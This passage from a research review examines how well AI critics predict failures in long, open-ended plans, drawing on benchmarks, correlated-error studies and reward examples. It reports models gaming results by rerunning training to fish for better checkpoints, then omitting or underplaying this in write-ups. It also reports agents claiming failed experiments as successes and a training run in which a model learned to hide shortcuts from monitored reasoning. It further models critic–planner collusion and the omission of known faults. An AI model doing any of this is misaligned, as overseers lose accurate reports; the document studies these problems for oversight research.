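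## Does criticism hold up on harder, longer and more open-ended plans?

The file move takes five steps, and anyone can check afterwards whether the files are intact. People also want criticism of plans that run for months and have no such check, such as a research project or the design of a car. Criticism can get worse on these plans for at least five reasons, each of which needs a different remedy. A more ambitious file move shows how they differ:

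| What changes | Example | Why criticism gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Harder task | One server runs a database, and copying its files while it is running corrupts them. | A critic that doesn't know this about databases can't predict the fault. |
| Longer plan | The move takes 200 steps. | The critic has to notice that step 12 will spoil step 170. |
| More rounds | The company has the critic review the plan ten times. | The critic finds most of the real faults early and keeps adding false ones. |
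| Stronger planner | A much better model writes the plan. | The remaining faults are the ones a weaker critic can't spot. |
| No agreed test | The aim is to make staff "more productive". | Nobody can say for certain whether a predicted failure happened. |

### Harder tasks

Much of the evidence on hard tasks comes from having models look for errors in research papers, because authors eventually confirm some of their errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The errors include wrong steps in proofs, duplicated images, and numbers that differ between the text and a table. Each model received a whole paper and had to list every error and its location.

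OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, or about 15 false alarms for each real error. Son and colleagues counted any reported error missing from their list as a false alarm, so the true precision may be slightly higher. o3 also scored above 80% on four general tests of knowledge and reasoning, so those tests were evidently a poor guide to how well it would find errors.

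Models also differed in which kinds of errors they caught. In four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found less than 5% of the equation and proof errors but 44.4% of the duplicated figures.

Later scores are much higher. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 29 of SPOT's equation and proof errors, all from mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single pass. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), a review system built on the same model, found 26 (89.7%).

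Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with the original 21.1%, but that score covers every type of error, including errors in figures, which o3 was very bad at finding. They also used a more forgiving grader, and they acknowledge that the scores aren't directly comparable. Models have probably improved by less than the jump from 21% to 90% suggests. PAT's precision is also unknown. When Google offered it to authors at two conferences, 56% of survey respondents at one and 65% at the other found its feedback mostly or entirely factual.

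In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy for current models, so Litvak made harder ones by deleting information. GPT-5.5 then found 71, more than any other system. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that some might be unreported.

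This is a bad sign for criticism of plans, because many faults in plans are omissions, like the missing step for overnight edits in the original file move.

On planning problems, where a program can check the result, difficulty affects both the planner and the critic. In Bohnet and colleagues' tests, self-critique fell further behind a perfect checker on hard mazes, but on hard delivery problems the planner was the main limit.

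### Longer plans

Suppose a critic has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to each sound step, independently of the others. It will pass a sound plan of *n* steps with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for 10 steps, 61% for 50 and 13% for 200. A critic that rarely flags short plans wrongly could therefore flag nearly every long plan, even if all of them are sound.

Length also makes real faults harder to find, because many come from combining two steps that are harmless separately. Copying files overnight and deleting the originals are both reasonable, and the damage comes from doing one after the other. A plan with five steps has 10 pairs of steps to check, and a plan with 200 has 19,900.

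Block stacking offers the clearest comparison between self-critique and a perfect checker. Without voting, self-critique achieved 86% of the gain a perfect checker would give on problems with three to five blocks, but 63% on problems with up to seven. These plans are still very short, and the model dates from 2024, so current models may not show this drop until plans are much longer.

Jayaram and colleagues argue that a single pass over a long paper fails because the model can't do enough reasoning in one pass. PAT therefore splits the paper into sections and gives more computing time to the dense ones. Each reviewing agent focuses on one section but can see the whole paper, and a final agent merges their reports and searches the web for signs of invented claims. In one mathematics paper, the single pass accepted a false claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main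 theorem.

PAT also used more computation than the single pass, so splitting the paper may not account for all ten extra errors it found. The researchers didn't compare short papers with long ones. Still, the design would suit a long plan if each reviewer could see all of it. A reviewer who saw only the copying step of the file move would have no reason to worry about the deletion.

### Repeated rounds and when to stop

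If one review misses faults, a developer can ask for another. On SPOT, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in one run and 37.8% across four. If every error had the same chance of detection in each run, four runs would have found 1 − 0.816⁴, or 56%. The shortfall suggests that some errors are much easier to find than others, so extra runs add less and less.

In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found nothing new, although different sampling settings might have helped. Adding other companies' general models raised the total from 71 to 91. Adding a different model therefore looks more useful than rerunning the same one, but it also produces more to read. GPT-5.5 wrote 512 comments on the ten papers, and the eleven ranked systems together wrote 3,641, many of which presumably overlap. Litvak didn't check how many were correct.

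To illustrate the problem, Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that, on each pass, reports ten issues and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error. After ten passes, someone has to read about 100 issues to find roughly one critical error.

The following example shows when to stop asking for more criticism. A long version of the file move has 16 real faults. In each round, the critic finds half of the faults not yet found and raises six new false alarms. Each real fault found adds 1 point, and each false alarm subtracts 0.4 points, the same penalty as for the planner that worked with critics A and B.

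| Round | New real faults | New false alarms | Precision of the round | Value of the round | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 57% | +5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 40% | +1.6 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 25% | −0.4 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 14% | −1.4 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 8% | −1.9 | 3.5 |

The company should stop after round two, even though four real faults remain. More generally, if a plan has *N* faults, the critic finds a share *q* of the remaining ones in each round, and each round adds *F* false alarms that cost *c* each, then round *k* helps only if

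*Nq*(1 − *q*)^(*k* − 1) > *cF*.

A developer who uses the average precision so far to decide when to stop will stop too late. With *c* = 0.4, a round needs a precision of at least 29% to be useful. Precision falls below that in round three, but the average over all rounds so far stays above it until round seven.

The right number of rounds also depends on the stakes. If each fault could destroy the only copy of the accounts and finding it were worth 10 points instead of 1, the company should run six rounds. If the planner revised the plan after every false alarm and often broke something, the company should run fewer.

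In practice, nobody knows how many faults a plan has. One way to estimate the number is to have two copies of the critic review the original plan separately, then confirm which of their reports are real. If each copy finds eight real faults and they have four in common, the estimate is 8 × 8 / 4 = 16. The estimate will usually be too low, because both copies find the easy faults and neither finds the ones the model can't detect at all, like Litvak's seven omissions.

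A simpler rule is to check a sample of the new reports after each round and stop when too few are real. *The More the Better?* (2026) compares a single model with a team of models on a financial review task, measuring both the share of defects caught and the share of clean items wrongly flagged. In its pilot, the team did better than the single model only on defects that came with an explanation, so extra reviewers may help with some kinds of defects and not others.

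### Planners that are stronger than their critics

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models of several sizes to summarise one aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw. Each model learned all three tasks together, so any knowledge it used to judge a summary should also have been available for describing the flaw.

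The researchers then had a model write two summaries and chose between them using either the model's judgement of which was more likely to be flawed or its written criticisms, which people had rated for seriousness. Choosing by the model's judgement gave better summaries than choosing by its criticisms, and the gap was about the same in large models as in small ones. The models could apparently detect that some summaries were flawed but could not write criticisms explaining why.

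Saunders and colleagues also suggest that part of the gap might arise because a model recognises a careless author's writing style and guesses that the summary is flawed without identifying the flaw. On addition and reading comprehension, however, the criticisms did better than the judgements.

Better models also wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. People found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries but less than 70% of the strongest models'. Even among summaries where people had found a flaw, critics had more trouble with those from larger models. But larger models were also better critics, and their criticism improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise. A planner that criticises itself might therefore still find its flaws as it improves, but if a company upgrades its planner and keeps its old critic, the critic could miss a larger share of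 the flaws.

Models still often fail to say what they can correctly judge. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models about 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between what they judged and what they said. The test was about novelty, not flaws, but it suggests that better models won't necessarily report more of what they can work out.

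To address this, Zyskind collected the model's judgements separately and built the answer from them, which raised the share of plain statements from 8% to 95%. A developer could similarly ask the model for a yes-or-no prediction of whether the plan will fail, separate from its written review. If the model predicts failure but its review lists no faults, the plan needs another look.

Two results suggest that a strong planner doesn't need an equally strong critic. After training, Gandhi and colleagues' small critic helped even a much larger coding agent. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past results were more accurate than frontier models at predicting which of two research ideas would do better.

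Records of earlier attempts can improve a model's predictions even without training. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models predict how much various changes would improve a small language model. They compared each model's ranking of the changes with the measured results, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a useless one. The models scored between −0.36 and 0.62 without records of past experiments, and between 0.64 and 0.90 with them.

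More reasoning helped much less than adding records. For one model, raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting improved it to 0.89. These records came from the same training set-up as the predictions. In a test across five set-ups, records from the other set-ups raised the average correlation only from 0.63 to 0.73. A weaker critic with good records may therefore be enough for work that a company does repeatedly, but the records help much less on a new kind of plan.

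### Judging research proposals

Finding a flaw in a research proposal before the experiments begin can save months of work. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can find such flaws, using 1,099 proposals taken from submissions to ICLR, a large AI conference. Experts' ratings determine which proposals count as sound. With an ordinary prompt, models passed an average of 74.0% of the unsound proposals.

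However, expert ratings don't directly measure whether a project worked. Some projects with low ratings may have succeeded, and the experts presumably read the finished papers, not just the proposals. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), human reviewers who saw the results of research ideas found weaknesses, especially in the experimental design, that reviewers judging the ideas alone had overlooked. The models' low recall may therefore be partly due to the limited information in a proposal.

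Models can also be far too critical. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), researchers asked three open models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". All three answered yes for most of the articles, and Gemma 3 27B did so for almost all of them. Some of the articles surely had errors, but it is hard to believe that nearly all had clear ones.

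Models approved most of the unsound proposals in one test and judged most of the published articles flawed in the other. The tests used different models and texts, but they also asked different questions, and a model asked about errors is more likely to report some. When there is no agreed way to judge success, a developer may not notice that the wording of the question determined the verdict.

### Hazard analyses by models and engineers

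Safety engineers write failure hypotheses when they do a failure mode and effects analysis. They list the ways a process could go wrong and score each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to get a risk number, which they use to decide which failures to deal with first.

In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) used four models to suggest more possible failures in radiotherapy planning software that experts had already analysed twice. One of those analyses had found 290 possible failures. Of the models' 190 suggestions, 67 were duplicates, 44 were too vague, implausible or irrelevant, and 79 were new and usable. Those 79 were 64% of the suggestions left after removing duplicates, a respectable precision by this loose standard.

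Only 3 of the 79 passed the experts' threshold for high risk. The worst was that staff might skip their own quality checks because they assumed the software had already done them. The experts scored it 8 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 9 for difficulty of detection, a risk number of 360. Clinicians at two centres in South Africa found this plausible, though they had safeguards against it.

The models were poor at deciding which failures mattered. Their average risk number was 110, compared with 36 from the experts, mainly because they overestimated severity and difficulty of detection. The models also had help finding the 79 failures, since people guided them with repeated prompts and some supplied manuals. The researchers removed suggestions that matched the earlier analyses without counting them, so we can't estimate how many of the experts' failures the models would find.

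In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four older models, including GPT-4o, a diagram of the pipes and instruments in an industrial plant and asked them to analyze its hazards without human help. The models' worksheets closely resembled an expert's, with similarity scores above 86%, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. A manager skimming such a worksheet might not notice that the model hadn't reliably worked out what could happen in the plant.

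*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to use systems thinking or follow up on their earlier answers when they worked alone with two methods for analysing how the parts of a system affect each other. A critic needs both skills when a fault depends on several steps of a long plan.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison with engineers in *SAFARI*. They collected 3,000 cases, already analysed by certified safety engineers, in which a car applies driving force when it shouldn't. Nine models had to describe the hazard in each case and rate its risk.

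When the models saw solved examples and didn't have to write out their reasoning, they all scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. But no model scored above 0.20 for matching the engineers' account of how the situation would lead to harm. Wu and colleagues call the hazard descriptions plausible, but one with the wrong chain of events can lead engineers to fix the wrong thing.

The risk ratings were also weak. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall and gives each risk class equal weight. Asking the models to write out their reasoning raised the share of risky cases they rated as needing no special safety measures from 14.9% to 41.0%. Yet written reasoning also more than doubled one model's overall accuracy, probably because many cases did need no special measures.

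Written reasoning helped a great deal in block stacking, where each step of the check had a definite rule. Judging whether a driver could regain control of a car in the rain is much less certain, and a longer argument gives a model more chances to dismiss a real risk.

### Agents that overstate their own results

Experts' opinions are an unreliable test, and so is an agent's own report of what happened when it carried out its plan. Owen and Bye (2026) show why in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Their research group, Epoch AI, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch then compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen.

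Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after a correction for slower training, and Fable's gave no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would make their method look better. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were.

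*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes similar behaviour in four attempts at autonomous research. Agents claimed success when their experiments had clearly failed, partly because they judged the results from their own summary files rather than the raw logs.

The Epoch result is mostly evidence about how honestly models report their results. The models wrote their reports after the experiments, and Epoch hadn't asked them to predict what would fail. A model could foresee that its method was likely to fail, try it anyway, and then oversell the result. Both models recognised the problem with the reruns but left it out of their reports, much like the unstated flaws in Saunders and colleagues' summaries.

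The wasted computing time is weak evidence of poor foresight, since a model that predicted results well would have used more of that time on methods that worked. But researchers also try methods they know will probably fail, and this was only one task. The clearest lesson is that an agent shouldn't judge whether its own predictions came true.

### A test on long real tasks

Of the tests on papers, proposals and hazards, only SPOT measured both recall and precision, and it used finished papers. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to record predictions before a long project starts and score them against what happens. Wang and colleagues came close in their experiments with training records, because they hid each result from the model until it had made its prediction. But their models predicted how much a change would help rather than what would go wrong.

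The predictions also have to be specific enough to be proved wrong. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which every research proposal must state in advance the result that would refute it. Failure hypotheses could meet the same requirement. For example, "Staff will edit at least one file after the agent copies it and before the switch" can be checked the next morning.

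Researchers could collect several hundred real projects, lasting from a day to several months, and run the test like this:

1. Before each project starts, the planner and a separate critic each write up to ten failure hypotheses. Each hypothesis gives a cause, a step, a probability and a sign that would confirm or refute it.
2. An independent person seals the lists so that they can't change the plan. That person opens a list early only if it predicts serious and irreversible harm, and then scores the project separately.
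3. People outside the project record what went wrong, using logs and not the agent's report.
4. Judges who don't know who wrote each hypothesis match it to those records.

The bicycle maker kept three shops because of a warning, so it could not find out whether the warning was right. Sealing the lists solves this problem because nobody can act on a warning while it is sealed.

The test also needs a fixed checklist of the most common failures in past projects, because generic predictions such as "the project will run late" are often correct. A critic should get credit only for what it adds to the checklist. Researchers could separately mark the hypotheses that a program could have tested before the project began, to see how much of the critic's work an outside checker could do.

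The three views predict different results. If self-critique is good enough, the planner's recall and precision should stay about the same as projects get longer. If a separate critic is better, its lead over the planner should hold or grow. If only outside checkers are reliable, the hypotheses that no program could test should rarely do better than the checklist.

Researchers would need about 100 failures from short projects and 100 from long ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 60% on short projects to 40% on long ones. If half of the long projects fail, they would need 200 long projects. A company that already logs its agents' work would mainly have to add the sealed lists and pay people to score them.

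## Do planner and critic fail together or collude?

In the file move, the planner relies on a count of files, which can't reveal overnight edits. Suppose a critic reads the plan and passes it anyway. The table gives three possible causes:

| Cause | In the file move | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Both models believe that if the counts match, the files match too. | Use a critic with different knowledge, or a test that compares the files |
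| Leniency | The critic would have noticed the fault in a stranger's plan, but it wrote this one itself. | Present the plan as someone else's |
| Joint rewards | Training rewarded both models whenever the critic approved a plan. | Reward the critic for confirmed faults |

Planner and critic could also coordinate deliberately. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) mentions scheming between similar agents as a possibility.

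### How much a second critic adds

Suppose that a set of plans contains 100 faults and that each of two critics misses 30 of them. If their mistakes are independent, the second critic misses 30% of the 30 faults that the first one missed, so 9 get past both. If the second critic misses two thirds of those 30 faults, 20 get past both. It then catches only 10 faults that the first critic missed, instead of 21.

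Two critics will miss some of the same faults just because those faults are hard to see. Suppose there are 50 easy faults and 50 hard ones, and each critic misses 10% of the easy faults and 50% of the hard ones, or 30 in total. If their mistakes are independent within each group, both will miss 1% of the easy faults and 25% of the hard ones, or 13 in total. If both actually miss 20, only the additional 7 need another explanation, such as similar training data.

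In the main comparison of Song's experiment with planted errors, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they shared 65. GPT-5.4 therefore caught 29 of the errors that Claude missed, rather than the 40 expected under independence. The overlap is moderate, and may be partly because some errors are harder for any reviewer to find.

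Changing the model reduced the overlap only slightly. Two reviews by Claude shared 52% of their findings on average, while a review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 shared 46%. Claude and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash shared 37%, but overlap can also be lower because one reviewer finds less.

A different model also makes its own mistakes. By Song's rough keyword count, about 9% of the false alarms from the other companies' models came from gaps in their knowledge. Most of these were complaints that a real feature or tool didn't exist. In the file move, a critic might reject a copying command released after the critic's training ended.

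### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

The danger is that the planner and critic make the same mistake. If they make different mistakes, the failure may still be caught. For example, if the planner wrongly assumes that the file count detects edits and the critic wrongly predicts that the count will take all night, the critic will object, and someone may look at step three.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company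 agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and size.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because test writers make some wrong answers more tempting than others. Two people who had never met would also agree more than 33% of the time. The finding about accuracy is more worrying, since a developer who wants a good planner and a good critic will probably choose two of the most accurate models.

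Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It builds on a simpler score called error consistency:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The two critics that both miss 20 of the 100 faults also both catch 60, so they agree on 80. Independent critics would agree on 58 (49 caught and 9 missed). The score is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

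One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Two better models can be safer than two weaker ones even if their mistakes are more similar. Suppose two weaker critics each miss 30% of faults and their mistakes are independent, so 9% of faults get past both. If two better critics each miss 10% and share half of those misses, only 5% get past both. A developer who assumed the better critics' mistakes were also independent would wrongly expect 1%.

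*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine newer models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

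To express this as a number of independent votes, Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

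Some of the 51 unanimous errors may not be errors in the ordinary sense. In about half of them, the models reported a contradiction where most people didn't, so they may just apply a stricter definition of contradiction. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

The accuracy figures don't apply directly to criticism, because critics don't have to vote. One objection is enough if somebody can confirm it. The 51 items matter more, since a fault that all nine critics miss stays in the plan under any voting rule.

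### Does a model go easier on its own work?

Goel and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Liu and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that models acting as judges favour their own outputs. Developers often respond by choosing a different model as the judge. To test whether this is enough, Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without giving the judges an answer key.

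When Qwen2.5-72B was the judge, it accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Shared errors could make a judge appear to favour the model it is marking. Without an answer key, the judge has to work out the answer itself, and if it makes the same mistake as the model, it will accept the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate weaker models for this reason.

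*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a stricter comparison, on questions about medical images. It looked only at wrong answers, hid which model had written each one, and adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how convincing each model's errors are. Every model was still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had written that answer itself. The models can't have been reacting to a label, though they might have recognised their own style. A simpler explanation is that a model that misread an image once may misread it again.

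The two causes are also hard to tell apart in the maths solutions in *Hard2Verify*. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at rejecting errors in its own solutions than in those by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors, so those errors may just have been hard to spot.

To isolate leniency, an experiment has to keep the error the same and change only who appears to have made it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did this with 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. Tsui put each error in the user's message in one version of the problem, and in the other inserted it into the model's own reply and let the model continue. Some of the errors were trivial, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3.

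Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

1 − (share corrected in its own reply / share corrected in the user's message).

A model that corrects 60% of the user's errors and 21% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models. The models could correct the same errors in the user's text, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why they missed their own.

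The cause seems to be training data, since models learn from polished answers that seldom contain a mistake followed by a correction. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that did contain corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no training, reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. Models trained to reason at length had little or none of it, so the blind spot is probably a minor problem for the models developers now use as planners.

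The 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui inserted, most of which the models could easily recognise, so it doesn't measure the share of its own faults that a planner overlooks. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors they had the knowledge to catch. Attributing the remaining 90% or so to a user made no difference, perhaps because the models lacked the knowledge to catch them.

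Many self-critique methods avoid the blind spot. Bohnet and colleagues' block-stacking method and PreFlect both give the plan to the model in a new prompt, so it appears as someone else's text. The blind spot matters more for an agent that reviews its work as it goes, in the same conversation.

### Does a critic from another family help?

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 37 models and nine sets of problems in areas such as logic, mathematics and general knowledge. Models checked their own answers, those of other models in the same family (such as Llama or Qwen), and those of models from other families.

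They measured how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying until the critic approved an answer. Suppose 60% of a solver's answers are right and the critic approves 95% of those. If it also approves half of the wrong answers, 57 / (57 + 20), or 74%, of the accepted answers will be right, a gain of 14 points. If it approves only a fifth of the wrong answers, 57 / (57 + 8), or 88%, of the accepted answers will be right, a gain of 28 points.

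Gains were largest when a model checked answers from another model family and smallest when it checked its own. They shrank as the two models' answers became more similar. Models better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers when they checked their own work or their family's, but slightly fewer when they checked another family's.

Part of the advantage may come from differences in model strength. A strong model's own answers are mostly right, which leaves little to gain from checking them, and weaker models' errors are easier to catch. Strong models also tend to check themselves without being asked, so a further check by the same model adds less. By a keyword count, 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's contained some self-checking, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

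Song's test of mixed pairs was less conclusive, but Lu and colleagues' results make a model from another family a sensible default critic, provided it is strong enough. In *Hard2Verify*, Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't identify errors made by GPT-5 and Gemini, although it belonged to a different family from both. None of these experiments used plans. A critic from another family also won't help if neither model knows that the staff work late.

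Differences between models may be useful in training too. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when the two made different mistakes before training, presumably because the smaller model's labels gave it more new information. A developer who trains a critic on another model's critiques could choose that model partly because it differs from the planner.

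### When both models gain from approval

Training can also make a critic approve plans whose faults it could find. Suppose a developer, intending to reward good plans, trains a planner and a critic together and gives each 1 point whenever the critic approves a plan.

In this hypothetical example, a careful plan has a fault 10% of the time and a quick one 50% of the time. Planning carefully costs the planner 0.2 points in extra computation, and checking a plan costs the critic 0.2. A critic that checks finds every fault and raises no false alarms. The last column shows a different set of rewards, in which the planner gets 1 point if its plan works in a test and the critic gets 4 points for each fault that the test confirms. Each cell gives the planner's average score and then the critic's:

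| Planner | Critic | Faulty plans approved | Both rewarded for approval | Rewards for working plans and confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Checks | 0% | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.2 |
| Careful | Approves everything | 10% | 0.8, 1.0 | 0.7, 0 |
| Quick | Checks | 0% | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5, 1.8 |
| Quick | Approves everything | 50% | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 0 |

When approval earns the reward, the critic always scores more by approving every plan, and the planner then has no reason to be careful. Both end up with the maximum score, and half of the approved plans are faulty. The developer would see a 100% approval rate, which would look excellent. Neither model needs to know what the other is doing, because training strengthens whatever behavior scored well.

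With the other rewards, the planner does better by being careful, whatever the critic does. The critic then does better by checking, so no faulty plan gets through.

A reward shared by the planner and critic becomes harmful when it depends on the critic's approval and nobody checks the result. The pitfall critic PAWM was instead rewarded through the agent's success, so approving a bad action did not increase its reward.

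Rewarding the critic for confirmed faults gives it less incentive to check as the planner improves, because there are fewer faults to find. When 10% of plans have a fault, checking raises the critic's expected score only if each confirmed fault earns more than 2 points, and when 1% do, the threshold rises to 20. Instead of raising the reward, the developer could plant faults in some of the plans, as OpenAI did when it trained CriticGPT, so that the critic always has some to find.

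The critic also scores most when the planner is careless. If the developer pooled the two scores, a quick planner with a checking critic would earn 2.3 points, while a careful planner with the same critic would earn only 0.9, so the planner would learn to write faulty plans for the critic to find. The two models therefore need separate rewards. Real critics also raise false alarms, which should lower their scores. The test must be independent too, because a third model that earns points for agreeing with the critic would bring back the original problem.

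### Google's training penalty and silence about shortcuts

A planner can also learn not to report faults it has noticed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a training run that produced something similar. The run penalized shortcuts, meaning solutions that earn a high grade without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, where the model sometimes discussed the shortcuts it was taking.

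The main figures, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), show that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, but solutions with the typical features of a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall is in how often the model openly discussed shortcuts, not in how often it took them, so anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as their typical features, the number it took without openly discussing them roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1).

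This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not generalise. But in a comparable Google run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the first run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

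Unlike private reasoning, a request for failure hypotheses makes it clear to the model that someone wants a list of faults, but the same pressure to leave faults out can still arise. If a developer rejects every plan whose planner reports a serious fault and rewards every plan that gets through, the planner gets more reward by omitting the fault.

Paying the planner for honest reports can correct this, but only within limits. Suppose an approved plan earns 1 point, and a separate critic has a probability *d* of finding a fault that the planner didn't report. A planner that keeps quiet about a fault earns 1 − *d* on average. If it earns *r* for reporting a fault that turns out to be real, honesty pays when

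*r* > 1 − *d*.

But *r* must also stay below 1, or the planner could get as much reward by writing faulty plans and reporting the faults. If the critic finds half of the unreported faults, *r* can be between 0.5 and 1. If it finds only a tenth, *r* has to be between 0.9 and 1, and if it finds none, no value works. A penalty for unreported faults that are discovered would widen the range, but the developer would still need a way to find them. Self-critique therefore becomes more honest when an independent critic or checker is likely to find what the planner leaves out.

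DeepSeekMath-V2, which assessed its own proofs while a separate critic graded them, had rewards of this kind.

### How to measure independence

Two critics' separate error rates don't reveal whether they miss the same faults. A developer needs a record of which faults each one missed, which could come from an experiment like this:

1. Collect faulty plans from at least two planners. Confirm the faults by running the plans in a simulator, or have people plant them.
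2. Have each model criticise every plan without knowing who wrote it. Count the faults that both models miss, and compare this with the number expected if their mistakes were independent.
3. Make that comparison separately for easy and hard faults, using other critics' results to decide which are which. Any overlap that remains is evidence of shared errors.
4. Give the critics the same plans again, labelled as their own work or as a stranger's. The text hasn't changed, so any difference in what they miss is leniency.
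5. If the planner and critic train together, repeat the test afterwards with new planted faults. If the critic now passes faults that it used to catch, the rewards may have taught it to approve.

The test also needs sound plans, so that the developer can count false alarms.

An experiment would need roughly 90 known faults to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between two critics' misses, which is about the level in Song's main comparison. A company that already keeps records of failed plans could run an experiment of this size. Kohli's formula then converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent critics. The critics that share two thirds of their misses have a correlation of 0.52, so together they are equivalent to 2 / 1.52, or about 1.3, independent critics.

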